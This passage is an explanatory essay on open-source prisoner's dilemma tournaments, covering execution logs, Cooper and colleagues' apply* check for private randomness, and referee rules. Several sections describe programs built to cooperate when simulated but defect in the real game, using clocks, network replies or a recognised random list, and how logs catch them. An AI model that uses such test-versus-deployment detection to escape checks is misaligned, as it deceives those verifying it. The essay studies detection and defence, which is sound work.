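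The argument also covers runs that read other things. Lecture notes for Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022) call this the finite use principle. The notes are about programs that can ask yes-or-no questions of an outside source, called an oracle. A run that halts has asked only finitely many questions, and it would be exactly the same with any other oracle that gave the same answers to them.

So you can use the log to see which parts of the opponent's context you need to get right. If q looked up three entries in a database of a million, your result holds in the game as long as those three entries are still the same. For GrudgeKeeper, what matters is whether your name is on the list.

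The log can also save you from running q again after you edit p. GrudgeKeeper reads only the first line of its opponent, so you can rewrite everything below that line without changing GrudgeKeeper's move. If the log shows that q never read p, q plays the same move against every opponent.

All of this depends on a complete log. DepthReader, which cooperates only when another program is running it, never executes a command that looks like a read. It nests calls until it gets an error, so the log has to include the error. Threads are harder to log because the order in which the computer switches between them is an input. If one thread counts while another works, the program can use the count as a clock. A less obvious input is the order in which Python lists a set of words, which can vary from one process to the next.

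To play C in the test but D in the game, a program has to read something that differs between the two. A complete log will list what it read, so a false C can't go unnoticed.

### A symbol for private randomness

Cooper and colleagues build a check of this kind into their programs. In their games with a shared list of random numbers, each program also gets a private list. Their function apply* runs another program and returns its action if the program never accessed the private list. Otherwise it returns a special symbol, Rᵢ for player i.

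On an ordinary computer, apply* would return the symbol if the program loaded, compared or calculated with the contents of any memory location that holds private numbers. Passing the list on to another run doesn't count as reading it, because the program passes only the list's address. Reads inside a further apply* call don't count against the program that made the call either.

If the source code and shared numbers are fixed, apply* returns the same result for every private list. The list can't affect the run until the program first accesses it, so the program accesses it either in every case or in none. If it does, apply* always returns the symbol; if it doesn't, apply* always returns the same action. A program can therefore run others through apply* without becoming unpredictable itself.

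MostlyCooperates defects 5% of the time, and it takes 59 cooperative runs to rule out a defection rate that high at 95% confidence. But if MostlyCooperates draws from its private list, apply* returns the symbol on the first run, because the program reads a random number even when it is about to cooperate. You can't infer the defection rate or the move you will face from the symbol.

Cooper and colleagues use apply* so that programs can punish private randomising. They considered letting programs see the private draws instead, but the draws in the nested runs would then be correlated in a way that the real players' draws are not, which would complicate their results. In the equilibria they construct, the other programs punish the symbol, so nobody has a reason to trigger it.

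You could use the same idea in the prisoner's dilemma:

```
CleanCopier(opponent):
    action, log = run opponent on my_source
    if log lists anything except my_source: return D
    otherwise:                              return action
```

MostlyCooperates averages about 2.95 against the ordinary copying program but 0.05 against CleanCopier, because CleanCopier always defects against it. MostlyCooperates's author could get 3 by deleting the random number and submitting CooperateBot.

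### False alarms

A program can read a random number without using it to choose its move. It might ignore the number, or use it to decide which of two checks to do first when both have to pass. CleanCopier defects in either case.

The ε-grounded FairBot is a more serious example. It always cooperates with an ordinary copying program, but it draws a random number to decide whether to stop, so CleanCopier defects against it. The two then score no higher than the FairBot and DefectBot do against each other, so the false alarm substantially lowers both payoffs. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having their programs draw the stopping point from the shared list, which apply* ignores.

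You can reduce false alarms by following what happens to a number after the program reads it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did this with a different input, to measure how much programs written by language models rely on their opponents' code. They marked the input containing the opponent's source and traced it through assignments, function calls and conditions. (The programs used it most in the first of ten rounds, and much less once they had past play to go on.)

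If you mark the random number instead, you can accept a run in which the number never affected the returned action or any condition the program tested. This rule accepts a program that reads a random bit and ignores it, but wrongly rejects one that tests the bit and returns C either way. You could add a rule for that case, but by Rice's theorem no set of rules will accept every program whose move doesn't depend on the random number without also accepting some whose move does.

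### Six programs

Here is how the test works on six short programs. The first four are:

```
WordChecker(opponent):
    if opponent contains the word "cooperate": return C
    otherwise:                                 return D

BitIgnorer(opponent):
    b = next random bit
    return C

ClockTrap(opponent):
    if opponent is not identical to TARGET: return C
    if the time is before noon:             return C
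    otherwise:                              return D

NetworkCaller(opponent):
    reply = ask my author's server for a move
    return reply
```

The other two are the copying program and ModelCaller, which sends its opponent's source to a language model and returns the model's answer.

| Program | What the log lists besides your source | Is one run enough? | What else you need |
|---|---|---|---|
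| WordChecker | Nothing | Yes | Nothing |
| BitIgnorer | A random bit | Yes, but the log doesn't prove it | A run with the other value of the bit, or a look at the source |
| ClockTrap | Nothing, unless your source is TARGET | Yes, unless your source is TARGET | If it is, a clock set to the time of the game |
| NetworkCaller | The server's reply | No | The reply that it will get in the game |
| Copying program | Whatever your own program reads | Yes, if your program halts on it and reads nothing else | A closed program of your own |
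| ModelCaller | The model's answer | Usually not | The same model, prompt and settings, in a mode that gives repeatable answers |

A search of ClockTrap's source would find the clock command and reject the program. But if your source is anything other than TARGET, the log of a run on it will show that the command was never executed, so the result holds. The run has to use your own source, because a clean log from a run on someone else's doesn't show whether yours is TARGET.

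NetworkCaller is the most dangerous of the six, because its author can have the server return C for every request until the game starts. A referee could fetch one reply and give it to every run, but banning the network would be simpler.

The copying program's log depends on the program you submit. If the log lists a random number, your program drew that number when the copying program ran it. You can get a clean log by submitting a closed program that doesn't run its opponent.

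### Rules that make one run enough more often

A referee can make most of this checking unnecessary by choosing a language with no commands for reading files, clocks or the network. Such a language can still be quite powerful. Duclaux and colleagues let programs search for proofs of limited length about their opponents. The search may be very long, but it is a fixed calculation that reads nothing from outside. Because the limit is on proof length, not running time, the result is the same on every computer.

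After the 2013 tournament, people proposed several reforms along these lines. One commenter wanted to ban clocks, threads and all but a few libraries, such as one for random numbers. Programs would then lose the timer threads that had protected some of them from slow opponents, and an entrant had objected to such a ban before the tournament for this reason. The referee can restore the protection by providing a built-in function that runs an opponent for a chosen number of steps, so it makes sense to introduce step counts at the same time as the ban.

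The commenter also suggested a restricted version of Python in which programs couldn't write to global variables or inspect the stack of unfinished calls. If a program can write to global variables, running it can alter the program that started the run. One entrant noticed that in the 2013 set-up, a program might be able to redefine the word "if" for any program that ran it, and perhaps force that program to cooperate. The induction proof assumes that a run can't alter the program that started it.

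Without lasting storage, programs couldn't save the results of runs and reuse them, which Cooper and colleagues' programs need to do to keep their expected running time finite. The referee's run function could store the results instead. For closed programs, a stored result is always the same as the result of a new run.

Others preferred to keep Scheme, but with only one way to set a variable and one kind of loop. This would make programs less convenient to write without reducing what they can compute.

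The commenter who wanted to ban clocks also asked about allowing only primitive recursive functions. In such a language, the number of times a loop repeats is fixed before it starts, so every program halts. That would remove the main condition for relying on one run. But an entrant replied that programs could then no longer run arbitrary opponents, which many of the 2013 entries did.

The entrant was right, because if programs in such a language could run any other program in full, you could write the contrary program, which runs its opponent on the opponent's own source and returns the other action. That program would never halt on its own source, which is impossible in a language where every program halts. The language can still let programs run each other for a limited number of steps, but opponents can then stall, as Staller does against TimedCopier.

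A more drastic proposal hid the source and let programs only run their opponents. This rules out the exact-copy program and every program that searches for proofs. One run would still reveal a closed opponent's move, but the referee would have to supply the log because you couldn't check the source for a clock command.

Publishing the seed makes random programs repeatable but removes the secrecy that players need in rock-paper-scissors, though not in the prisoner's dilemma. A referee could also provide both a public and a private list of random numbers, as Cooper and colleagues do. Players who want others to predict their programs can then draw from the public list, and the log will record who used the private one.

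The referee should publish the list of numbers only after everyone has submitted. In Cooper and colleagues' programs, nested runs receive the list with some numbers missing from the front, so an author who knew the full list in advance could write a program that recognises it, cooperates in every nested run and defects in the real game. After the list is published, you could still find out the opponent's move by running its program once, but it would be too late to change your own.
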